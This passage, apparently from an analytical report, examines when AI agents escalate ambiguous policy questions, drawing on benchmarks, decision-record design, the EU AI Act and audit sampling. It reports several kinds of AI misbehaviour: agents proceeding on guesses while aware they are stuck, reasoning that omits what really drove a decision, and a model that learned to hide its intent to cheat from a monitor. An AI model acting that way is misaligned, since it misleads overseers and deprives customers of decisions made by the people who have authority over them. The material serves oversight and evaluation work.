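The researchers also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures, and the patterns differed by model family. The GPT models rarely noticed that information was missing and proceeded on a wrong belief. Gemini was less consistent. On database tasks it asked fairly often, but many of its questions were too broad to get an answer. Claude tended to notice the problem but not resolve it. In 45% of what the researchers classed as its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. A company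 that considers knowingly going ahead worse than not noticing would judge Claude's failures more severely, although Claude had the highest recall on the database tasks.

Training can improve how well agents judge when to ask. In *HiL-Bench*, a summary of their work, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe training a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward for the share of gaps found. Ignoring the final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap. A developer could make the agent more or less ready to ask by changing the 0.3 and 0.1 values. Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and a model trained on only one type of task also improved on the other. The size of the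 gain is uncertain because the test used just 30 tasks of each type.

### Models released since mid-2026

The April scores are already out of date. In early December 2026 the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* included these results, which appear to be the share of all 300 tasks that a model completed in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
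| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

These scores can be compared with one another but not with the April figures, since Opus 4.6 scores 38% here and averaged about 24% in the paper. The best models now complete about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6. Newer models don't always score higher, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5, though the margins of error overlap.

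An agent that scores 80% may still miss many escalations, because the score allows three attempts and a customer gets one. If the attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded in 41% of single attempts would score 80%. They are probably not independent, so the top model's single-attempt rate is likely to be between 41% and 80%. Part of the rise may also come from familiarity with the test, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public and developers could have trained on them or on similar ones.

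### What the agent believes about its user

In February 2026 Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing tests by deleting details such as a deadline, a file name or the format of a report. They then recorded how often each model asked a simulated user at least one question:

| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Software (SWE-Bench Pro) |
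|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

A low rate of asking is not always a fault. In 35 of the 100 software tasks, agents could reliably work out the missing detail, so they had little reason to ask. Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked about software and still completed 79% of those tasks without help.

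The number of questions the agent asked also depended on how its instructions described the user. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 ran 300 trials under each of several instructions. It asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 26 percentage points in the first case and 17 in the second. A company can therefore cause an agent to miss escalations with one sentence in its instructions.

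Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague wording could be more dangerous than missing wording. If a file's name was missing, an agent might detect that it was missing. If the instructions referred to "the file", the agent often picked one and carried on. Most company rules fail by being vague. The retailer's policy, for example, states a condition for refunds but states it vaguely.

### Models and the software around them

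To run as an agent, a model needs software called a harness, which controls what the model sees and carries out its actions. In *AM-BENCH* (October 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues tested five models in each of four harnesses. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. They ran every combination of model, harness and task version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

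Agents in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs on the incomplete versions, compared with between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three harnesses. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, though mainly because of NullClaw. Scale Labs' *HiL-Dynamics*, which examines HiL-Bench tasks in complete products such as Claude Code and Codex, likewise treats escalation as a capability of the whole system, not just the model. A retailer that buys a model with a good score may get different behaviour once its own team builds an agent around it.

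The versions with unclear constraints most resemble a problem of company rules, because the constraints cover what the agent may do, which data it may open and whose approval it needs. Ambiguous constraints lowered task completion only slightly, from 77% with full information to 72%, but they lowered compliance with the intended constraints from 99% of runs to 47%. When a constraint was missing altogether, agents complied in 5% of runs, though this is a harsher test because an agent may have had no sign that the restriction existed.

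Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they substituted the results of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% for tasks with a missing goal, but only from 33.7% to 36.8% for those with ambiguous constraints. The researchers concluded that agents rarely ask when constraints are unclear, so answering their questions better would help little in these cases unless they also asked more often.

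### Asking too late

An agent can also ask after it has already acted on its guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues supplied the missing information in 84 of the LHAW tasks at fixed points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. On the tool-use tasks where the goal was unclear, agents succeeded 40% of the time without the information and 80% when they had it from the start. The success rate was 78% when the information came at the 10% point and 50% at the 30% point, and by 70% it made no difference. These tasks take between six and 20 actions, so the information helped most when it arrived by roughly the first or second action. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

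In a separate experiment with 300 sessions of office tasks, the agents decided for themselves whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, too late to help much if the goal was unclear.

The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems an odd label for a model that asked nothing in almost half of a set of incomplete tasks. The rates are also much lower than the 87%, 79% and 32% that Pu and colleagues found for the same three models on tasks from the same source. The two groups chose different tasks and ran them differently, so a figure for how often a model asks means little without the details of the test. Newer models have since replaced all those in both studies.

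### Asking about the right things

An agent that asks often may still fail to ask the questions that matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, in which a human operator knew facts that the agent did not. Only some of these facts changed the best plan. The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that did and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better targeted than indiscriminate ones.

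Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* suggests a possible reason why agents proceed when they should ask. Recent models have become better at estimating how often they are right overall, but they have not consistently improved at telling which tasks they will get right. For example, an agent that gives itself a 70% chance of being right on every return, and is right 70% of the time, estimates its overall accuracy correctly but cannot tell which 30% to escalate.

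Zhou also found that simulated users are too helpful. When replying to an incorrect plan, real people left out the fact that would have corrected it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. So tests in which a language model answers the agent's questions probably overstate how much asking helps. The head of returns might reply "use your judgment" or answer a slightly different question, and the agent would have to ask again.

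### From planted gaps to company rules

Most of these studies concern missing task details rather than the meaning of an organization's rules. Pu and colleagues explicitly exclude requests with several valid interpretations. HiL-Bench includes ambiguous requests, but only if the missing information has a single correct answer that an agent couldn't guess. The jacket example fails both conditions, because "unused" has no settled meaning and an agent could guess between its only two plausible readings.

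This difference affects how visible the failure is. An agent that never asks fails nearly every task on HiL-Bench. At a returns desk, the same agent would close every request, and many of its decisions would be acceptable. The benchmark shows how a model behaves when guessing doesn't work, so a company may see far fewer signs of the same behaviour.

Some evidence from outside programming suggests that agents decide too readily. In August 2026 Scale Labs reported on 16 agent systems that had assessed 750 real patient cases, and all 16 committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed. That test also concerned facts about individual cases, so it is evidence of a general tendency to decide too soon but shows little about how agents read rules.

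The rates also do not apply to a working agent, because every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, while most returns have none. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 returns raise a doubtful question, and that the agent escalates 12 of these and 5% of the 980 clear ones. It sends 61 questions to the head of returns, 49 of them needless. Its recall is 60%, but its precision is only 20%. A test containing only doubtful cases would not reveal the needless questions.

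### Agents in everyday use

Figures from deployed agents are scarce. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. When Claude stopped of its own accord, these were the most common reasons:

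| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Vague requests accounted for 13% of the times Claude stopped. Nobody counted the vague requests on which it carried on, so these figures don't show how often it stops when a request is vague. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude also did the classifying. People who use a programming agent are usually available to answer questions, but a head of returns may not be.

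Public records of failures cannot show how often agents proceed when they should ask. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents with deployed agents from two public databases. They found that the records seldom describe the exchange between the person and the agent in detail, and that benchmarks do not cover it either. The databases also depend on somebody noticing a failure and reporting it, so they probably omit nearly all cases in which an agent should have asked but nobody noticed that it didn't.

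## What an AI agent should record when it decides not to escalate

A company can make missed escalations easier to notice by requiring its agent to write a decision record of what question it faced, how it answered and why it did not escalate. The record serves the same purposes as the reasons that *Remling* requires courts to give. Writing it makes the agent check whether it may decide alone, the customer can read a short version to learn why she lost, and somebody can use the full text to review the decision later.

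Each purpose affects the record's design. The agent has to write the record before it acts, because reasons written afterwards can only defend what it has already done. A retailer can enforce this by having its software block a refund or refusal until the record is complete. The customer needs a sentence or two in plain words. A reviewer needs to know what the agent could have read on the day, so the record must identify which versions of the documents were available then, as the company may since have rewritten them.

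### Two records of the same jacket

Here are two records for the customer who tried her jacket on once at home, assuming that it cost €80:

| Field | Boilerplate | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | Returns policy | "In unused condition", in-store returns policy |
| Question | Does the item qualify for a refund? | Does trying a jacket on once at home count as using it? |
| Rival readings | None | (a) A garment is unused until somebody wears it for its ordinary purpose. (b) It stops being unused as soon as the buyer puts it on. |
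| Reading chosen | The item does not meet the conditions. | None yet. Reading (a) gives a refund and (b) a refusal. |
| Ground for not escalating | The policy is clear. | None. The question decides the case, no guidance answers it, and both readings are reasonable. |
| Earlier ruling relied on | Company policy | None. A search of the guidance for "unused", "worn" and "tried on" found nothing. |
| Stakes | Low | €80 here, but the same words govern every garment bought in a shop. |
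| Reversibility | Reversible | The retailer can still pay after a refusal, but only if the customer complains. |
| Versions | Blank | Dated copies of the policy and guidance, the model's version and the agent's instructions |

Every entry in the boilerplate column would apply equally well if the agent had refused a kettle. The agent cannot finish the specific record, because it has no ground for deciding alone. It therefore has to escalate, and it can send what it has already written to the head of returns as its question.

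The rival readings matter most. An agent that must state the best reading against its own has to look for one, which is roughly what Bobek wanted judges to do. The agent could still choose a weak alternative that is easy to reject, but a reviewer who knows the policy would probably notice.

Stakes and reversibility help a reviewer decide which records to read first. They do not make a rule clearer, and CILFIT has no exception for small cases. A company may reasonably want such an exception for its agent. The head of returns could decide, for example, that customers get the benefit of the doubt on anything under €20. The agent would then be applying her decision and could cite it.

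The software around the agent should fill in whatever it can, including the time, the versions and the documents the agent opened, because an agent writing these entries from memory may get them wrong.

The customer does not need all nine fields. If the retailer had adopted the strict reading, it could tell her that it treats a garment as "used" once the buyer has tried it on, that the written policy does not define "used", and that she can ask a member of staff to look again. She could then see that the decision rested on an interpretation she could dispute, which would not be clear if she were told only that the jacket fails the returns conditions.

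### How much the agent should write

*Remling* asks for more explanation where outsiders find a reason harder to check. The same scale works for an agent:

| Ground | Situation | Sufficient entry |
|---|---|---|
| The question is irrelevant | The customer comes back after 45 days. | "Day 45 of a 30-day period. The meaning of 'unused' cannot change the outcome." |
| The policy owner has answered it | The head of returns has since ruled on jackets. | "Head of returns, 12 January: trying a jacket on at home is not use." |
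| Her answer covers a similar case | The customer walked across her carpet in new shoes. | "The ruling of 12 January allows customers to check the fit at home. Shoes need the same check, and these soles show no wear." |
| The answer is obvious | The jacket comes back muddy from a week's hike. | "The customer wore the jacket outdoors for a week. Even if trying on does not count as use, this does." |

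The agent can write the entry about the shoes only because the head of returns gave a reason for her ruling. If she had just answered "jackets are fine", the agent could not tell whether she would also allow shoes, and it should ask her. A policy owner who adds one sentence of explanation will therefore get fewer questions later.

Claims that an answer is obvious need the most support, because they rest on the agent's own judgment. The Dutch Supreme Court once checked its view with its foreign counterparts, and an agent's view can be checked in a similar way with less effort. The retailer's software could give the clause and the facts to several separate runs of the model, or to different models, without showing them the agent's answer. If they disagree, the agent should not call the answer obvious. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the models may all make the same mistake.

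### What should trigger a record

The simplest rule, that the agent writes a record whenever it notices doubt, would miss the worst cases, in which the agent reads "unused" one way and never considers another.

Other triggers depend less on the agent. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 returns raise a doubtful question, 15 of them about "unused" and five about terms that nobody has identified as unclear. With invented but plausible figures, four triggers might compare like this:

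| Trigger | Records per 1,000 returns | Doubtful questions covered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent notices doubt | 8 | 8 of 20 |
| The customer asks for somebody to check | 5 | 2 of 20 |
| The decision depends on a term flagged as doubtful | 60 | 15 of 20 |
| The stakes are high | 40 | 3 of 20 |

Requiring an AI agent to record its reasons for not escalating is easiest to justify when a customer has asked it to escalate, because she deserves a reply. The European Court of Human Rights has a similar rule, under which a court owes reasons only to a party who asked for a reference. Both rules help only people who know they can ask, and few customers know this.

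Flagging terms in advance works better, though it produces many records about clear cases. The head of returns can list the words that have caused arguments before. She can also have a model search the policy for ambiguities and check the results herself, much as DRIP-R did with Amazon's policy. Once "unused" is flagged, any return in which it could matter requires a record, whether or not the agent finds the word ambiguous. This should include returns the agent refunds, because refunding a tried-on jacket also depends on an interpretation of "unused", and software that checks only refusals would miss it.

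High stakes justify a record even when nobody has flagged the rule. Before the photo service's agent deletes a customer's family pictures as "inactive", it should have to write down what it takes the word to mean. An hour's delay would do almost no harm, but a wrong guess would destroy the pictures.

A sensible retailer would combine all four. The agent may still write "none" under rival readings when there is one, but because of the trigger the retailer at least has an entry to find and correct.

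### Abstentions and questions in CHAP

A published format exists for some of these entries. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, describe an open standard for work that people and AI agents share, which their company, Brightbeam AI, released as a draft in June 2026. A program called a coordinator checks each message between the participants and adds the ones it accepts to a log that only grows, so correcting an entry means adding another. Companies can also have participants sign their messages, and can link the entries so that later tampering can be detected.

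Under CHAP, an agent that formally abstains gives a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies, or a limit on its authority. The coordinator logs the abstention and passes the matter to a suitable person. This distinguishes an agent that declined to decide from one that crashed or ran out of time. A high abstention rate can be a sign of unclear policies or missing information, as well as of an overly cautious agent.

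An agent can also send what CHAP calls a whisper, a short mid-task question with a fixed set of answers, a deadline, and a default that applies if nobody replies. Shahid and colleagues suggest using one to ask whether to read a policy clause conservatively. In their example, an employee asks a company's HR bot whether parental leave covers adoption the same way as birth, which the policy doesn't settle. The bot offers the HR team three answers: the same, different, or case by case. Somebody in HR picks one in 30 seconds, and the bot stores the answer for the next employee who asks.

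The default needs to be chosen with care. The HR bot's default is "case by case", which leaves the question open. If the retailer's default were to refuse the refund, an unanswered whisper would result in a reading of "unused" that nobody in authority had chosen. The log would at least show that the agent asked and the head of returns did not reply, which helps in deciding who has something to fix.

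CHAP's identifiers can include the version of the agent and of the policy it applied. In another of the invented scenarios, the founder of a small software company replays the log of a disputed refund and finds that the same version of her bot gave seven other customers the same wrong policy. A retailer that learns it has misread "unused" would want to search for other affected customers in the same way.

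CHAP is weaker when an agent decides alone. It has entries for abstaining, asking and escalating, but apparently none for a question that an agent noticed and answered itself. A company could attach a decision record to the finished task, since the format accepts any content, but it would have to design the fields and enforce their use. One of CHAP's sample rules for human review shows the risk of omitting this record. The rule sends work to full review if the agent reports confidence below 0.70 and to a spot check if it reports between 0.70 and 0.85. Above 0.85, ordinary tasks get at most occasional sampling. An agent that missed the second reading of "unused" would probably report high confidence and avoid review. CHAP leaves each company to find out how reliable its agent's confidence figures are.

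They also accept that CHAP cannot stop a participant from putting false content, such as an invented citation, in a valid entry, and that it still needs pilots and comparative studies. Nothing yet shows that agents using CHAP miss fewer escalations.

### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some records compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. One group, in Annex III of the Act, covers systems for sensitive uses. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The other group, under Annex I, covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. An agent that handles clothing returns appears to belong to neither group, but one that screens job applications would normally count as high-risk. Suppose such an agent applies an employer's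 rule requiring "three years of relevant experience" and decides by itself that voluntary work does not count.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system or markets it under its own name | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
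| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months. | The same dates |
| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and inform people about whom the system helps to decide. | The same dates |
| 86 | The deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected (Annex III only). | 2 August 2026 on paper |

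The first three duties were also due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the regulation, the Act applies to systems put on the market before the new date only once their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

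Under *Article 12*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, logs of this kind have to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, rather than serve as decision records. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. The employer's agent could therefore comply by logging every application it opened and every score it gave, without recording that "relevant" had two meanings.

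Six months may also be too short. *Article 26* requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The Air Atlantis employees were still arguing in 2026 about a decision from 2009. Few disputes last that long, but a company should keep its records of a decision for as long as somebody can still sue over it.

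Article 86 comes closer to the duty in *Remling*. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's help site, the AI Act Service Desk, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" if a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The rejected applicant could argue that the employer's reading of "relevant" was one of the main elements of the decision. If so, an employer whose agent kept no decision record would struggle to answer her. The right does not cover critical infrastructure, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

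It is unclear whether anybody can use this right yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the 2026 amendments did not change the date for Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. An employer could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also covers Article 86, so an applicant rejected by a system from 2026 might have no right to an explanation even in 2028.

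### When the stated reason is not the real one

The main objection to decision records is that the reasons an agent records may have little to do with what produced its decision. Suppose the retailer's instructions include "keep refunds low". The agent refuses to refund the jacket and records that "unused" ordinarily means never worn. That may be a reasonable argument, but the agent would have given the refund without the instruction.

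Such influences are probably common, since small changes to the instructions altered how often models denied refunds in DRIP-R and how often they asked questions in the LHAW study. Neither study examined the models' stated reasons, but a record that discussed only the wording of the rule would have omitted the effect of the instructions.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this omission in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that admitted it, so a long explanation is not necessarily an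 honest one. If "keep refunds low" changed 100 decisions and the agent disclosed this at Claude's rate, 75 records would not mention it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower rates when nobody planted a hint. The researchers asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and constructed a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering.

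The two results are compatible because the first covers only cases in which something outside the question had changed the answer, while the second covers ordinary factual questions. A returns agent works under instructions and targets that favour some outcomes, so its situation is probably closer to the first. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages may be quite different for the agents of late 2026. Both also examined the reasoning a model writes before answering. A decision record can be further removed from what produced the decision, if the agent writes it for a reader after deciding in its working notes.

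Judges present the same problem, since nobody can check whether the reasons in a judgment are the judge's real reasons. Reviewers mostly test whether the stated reasons are sound, and they can do that for an agent too without knowing its real motive. If the agent cites a ruling by the head of returns, a reviewer can check that the ruling exists and covers the case. If the agent says the answer was obvious, a reviewer can look for a second reasonable reading.

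The retailer can also test the agent's recorded reason by rerunning the conversation. If removing "keep refunds low" cuts refusals from 90 in 100 runs to 40, the instruction influenced the decision, even if the agent attributed every refusal to the meaning of "unused". These reruns require the recorded versions of the model, the policy and the instructions, which are the fields that do not depend on the agent's honesty.

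The record cannot establish the agent's state of mind. An agent that entered "no rival reading" may still have considered one. An admission is better evidence, and a company that finds an admission like Claude's in HiL-Bench has good reason to treat the case as a knowing failure.

But the company should be careful about training its agent not to record admissions of doubt. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalized a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. If a retailer penalized every admission of doubt, its agent might likewise hide its doubts and fail to escalate just as often.

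### Cost and privacy

Unlike a court's reasons, an agent's reasons take more resources to read than to write. A 200-word record is about 300 tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge, so it costs less than one cent at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. A flagged term produces 60 records per 1,000 returns. Reading them all at two minutes each takes two hours, and reading one in ten takes 12 minutes. The retailer could read every record that claims an answer is obvious and only a sample of those that cite a ruling, because software can check most citations.

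Decision records can also collect personal information. A customer may mention that she is returning a jacket because of an illness or a pregnancy, and the agent doesn't need to copy this into an entry about the meaning of "unused". Shahid and colleagues advise companies to keep sensitive material outside the permanent log and store only a reference to it. They have not yet worked out how a log whose entries are never deleted fits with the right to erasure in EU data protection law. The retailer can avoid much of this problem by storing the customer's details separately from the question, the readings and the ground. It can then delete her details when the law requires and keep the rest, because the question of whether trying on a jacket counts as using it contains no information about her.

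## Finding escalations that were never made

Suppose the retailer's agent makes 100,000 decisions in a year and escalates 2,000 of them. The head of returns reads all 2,000 and finds that 1,500 raised a doubtful question and 500 did not. This tells her that the agent's precision is 75%, but she can't calculate its recall, because every question it missed is among the 98,000 decisions it didn't escalate.

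Many of these will be silent missed escalations, which leave no trace that there was a question to ask. The agent's record of refusing the jacket lists no rival reading, so it looks like the record of any clear case. The software around the agent may not raise an alarm. On the simulated airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), 78% of observed failures were silent and left the database in the wrong state. Those agents had broken fairly clear rules. Mistakes about a doubtful rule are even harder to notice, because either outcome may look acceptable.

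### What 300 decisions can show

The most direct method is to draw decisions at random from the 98,000 and have somebody who knows the policy read them. Suppose she reads 300 and finds three missed escalations. That is 1%, which suggests about 980 misses in all:

Recall = 1,500 / (1,500 + 980) = 60%

But three misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for three in 300 is 0.2% to 2.9%, so the agent may have missed anywhere from about 200 escalations (88% recall) to about 2,840 (35% recall). Even if she had found no misses, the interval would reach 1.2%, or nearly 1,200 misses.

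The reviewer's own mistakes can inflate the number of misses. If she wrongly calls one in 100 clear decisions doubtful, she will report about three misses in a sample of about 300 that contains none. A second person should therefore judge each apparent miss without knowing the reviewer's judgment.

### Sampling by risk

The retailer can learn more from the same amount of reading if it samples more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose its software puts 5,000 of the 98,000 decisions in a risky group, because they depended on a flagged term such as "unused" or because the customer asked for a person. The reader checks 100 decisions from this group and 200 from the other 93,000. She finds 18 misses in the first sample and none in the second.

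She has to scale each result to its own group. Eighteen per cent of 5,000 is 900 misses, which gives a recall of about 63%. If she divided 18 by 300 instead, she would get 6% and wrongly conclude that there were 5,880 misses.

The table compares random and risk-based samples of the same size. The intervals for the risk-based samples are approximate.

| Decisions read | Misses found | 95% interval for recall |
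|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 3 | 35% to 88% |
| 100 risky, 200 others | 18 and 0 | 36% to 73% |
| 1,300 at random | 13 | 47% to 74% |
| 300 risky, 1,000 others | 54 and 1 | 50% to 66% |

With 300 readings, sampling by risk rules out the lowest estimates of missed escalations but hardly changes the worst case. If the retailer reads 200 of 93,000 decisions and finds no misses, the 93,000 could still contain about 1,700. The retailer therefore has to keep reading decisions that look safe, which is tedious and easy to cut from a budget.

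Anthropic initially missed an incident in its own files because its search was too narrow. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts how the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incident of similar severity. However, software can't search for a second reading of "unused" in this way, because it doesn't leave traces as internet access does.

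### Auditing the policy text

A company can look for doubtful wording before any customer runs into it. In September 2026 Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, did this for two policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. He put four questions to each clause, with some help from AI tools. The examples here are from an invented returns policy:

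| Test | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the clause cover this situation at all? | The policy does not mention gifts. |
| Boundary | Does it settle the edge cases? | It allows 30 days but does not say whether the day of purchase counts. |
| Composition | Is it clear how it combines with other clauses? | Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded. Can a customer exchange one for a full-price item and return that? |
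| Assumption | Does it rely on something unstated? | It never defines "unused". |

Cao found 17 gaps by reading the text alone, 15 of them in the airline's policy. He then checked them against 1,968 runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Five of the gaps affected results, in seven of the 50 airline tasks. The models succeeded in 37% of their attempts at those seven tasks and 51% of their attempts at the others. GPT-5's success rate dropped the most, although it was the best of the three on the unaffected tasks. This is easier to explain if GPT-5 often chose a defensible reading that differed from the benchmark's than if the seven tasks were merely harder.

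Neither gap in the shop's policy caused trouble, because the shop's software closed both. For example, the policy did not say whether a customer could cancel an order after modifying it, but the software rejected any further change to a modified order. An audit of the text can therefore show where to look for missed escalations, but it gives little indication of how many an agent has missed. The audit also depends on the auditor's imagination. She might read "in unused condition" several times without thinking of a customer who tries a jacket on at home.

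How a company uses the list matters as much as the list itself. The airline's policy forbids changes to "basic economy" flights but lets any passenger change cabin. It does not specify whether a passenger can upgrade first and then change the flight. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, revised two tasks that depended on this question but did not change the policy. In one, the customer now asks for the upgrade and then the change, and the agent should agree. In the other, the customer refuses to upgrade, and the agent should refuse the change.

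Cao calls these opposite answers to the same question, which slightly overstates the conflict. The second customer no longer raises the question, and both tasks would fit a sentence Cao himself proposes, which says the agent must not suggest an upgrade as a way around the restriction unless the customer asks for it. But he is right that Sierra left the gap open, because the agent still has no rule for a new customer who is willing to upgrade but does not know to ask. A retailer would make the same mistake if it told its agent how to treat one customer's jacket but never defined "unused".

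### Rerunning cases and comparing the answers

Comparing several runs of the same decision can test an agent's claim that an answer is obvious, and it can also uncover questions that the agent should have referred. The retailer can rerun past decisions overnight and send those with differing results to a human reader. This needs no list of doubtful terms, so it can find wording that nobody had flagged.

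Cao's results support the idea. Between attempts, the same model's scores varied 1.62 times as much on the seven affected tasks as on the rest. But they varied on the rest too, because agents make ordinary mistakes and run into technical errors. So some of the cases with split results will raise no question for the head of returns.

The more serious problem is that runs can agree even when the wording is ambiguous. Suppose a model reads "unused" strictly 80% of the time. Five runs will all give the same answer in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 33%). If it reads the word strictly 95% of the time, they will all agree in 77% of cases. The method works worst on questions where models strongly favor the same reading, which are also the ones an agent is least likely to notice by itself.

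For example, under one of the airline's clauses, a customer who complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel can receive a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 handled a customer with a delayed flight four times, and each time it treated a change or cancellation as a condition of compensation. Whoever wrote the expected answer had read the clause as not requiring either, and Sierra later removed the certificate from that answer. A retailer that saw only GPT-5's four identical answers would conclude that the clause was clear.

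### Agents that remember a misreading

Many companies give agents a memory so the agents can learn from earlier cases. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, April 2026) points out that most of these memories treat the written policy as correct, so an agent that follows a badly written rule becomes more confident in behaviour that is "compliant but wrong".

The researchers tested this on τ²-bench tasks that four leading models had consistently failed because the policy's wording and the expected answer differed. They wrote three variants of each task: a simpler one, one with a different customer, and a more complicated one. Agents received feedback from a developer when they went wrong. Those with existing kinds of memory almost never succeeded. PolicyBank, which stores notes on what each rule requires and revises them after feedback, closed as much as 82% of the gap to what the researchers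 call a human oracle.

Memory makes a returns agent's missed escalations harder to find. Suppose the agent refuses to take back the first jacket and saves the note "trying a garment on counts as use". With the next customer, it finds the note and follows it. The second refusal looks better supported than the first because its record cites earlier guidance, although nobody in authority has decided the point. Reruns that use the same memory will also give the same answer. The retailer should rerun cases with the memory emptied and mark which notes come from the head of returns and which the agent wrote.

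Someone also has to be responsible for the feedback. Choi and colleagues treated the benchmark's original answers as the airline's true requirements, so their version compensates a delayed customer whether or not she changes her booking. Sierra decided that compensation does depend on the change. Both teams had to choose because there is no real airline to ask. In a real company, a developer who corrects the agent during testing could easily decide a question that the policy owner should decide, and the agent would then apply the developer's answer to every customer.

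### Planted cases

Random sampling is inefficient because missed escalations are rare. A company can instead plant cases that it knows should be escalated, as HiL-Bench does. If the retailer plants 200 doubtful returns and the agent escalates 130, its recall on them is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 72%. A random sample would have to be far larger to give such a narrow range.

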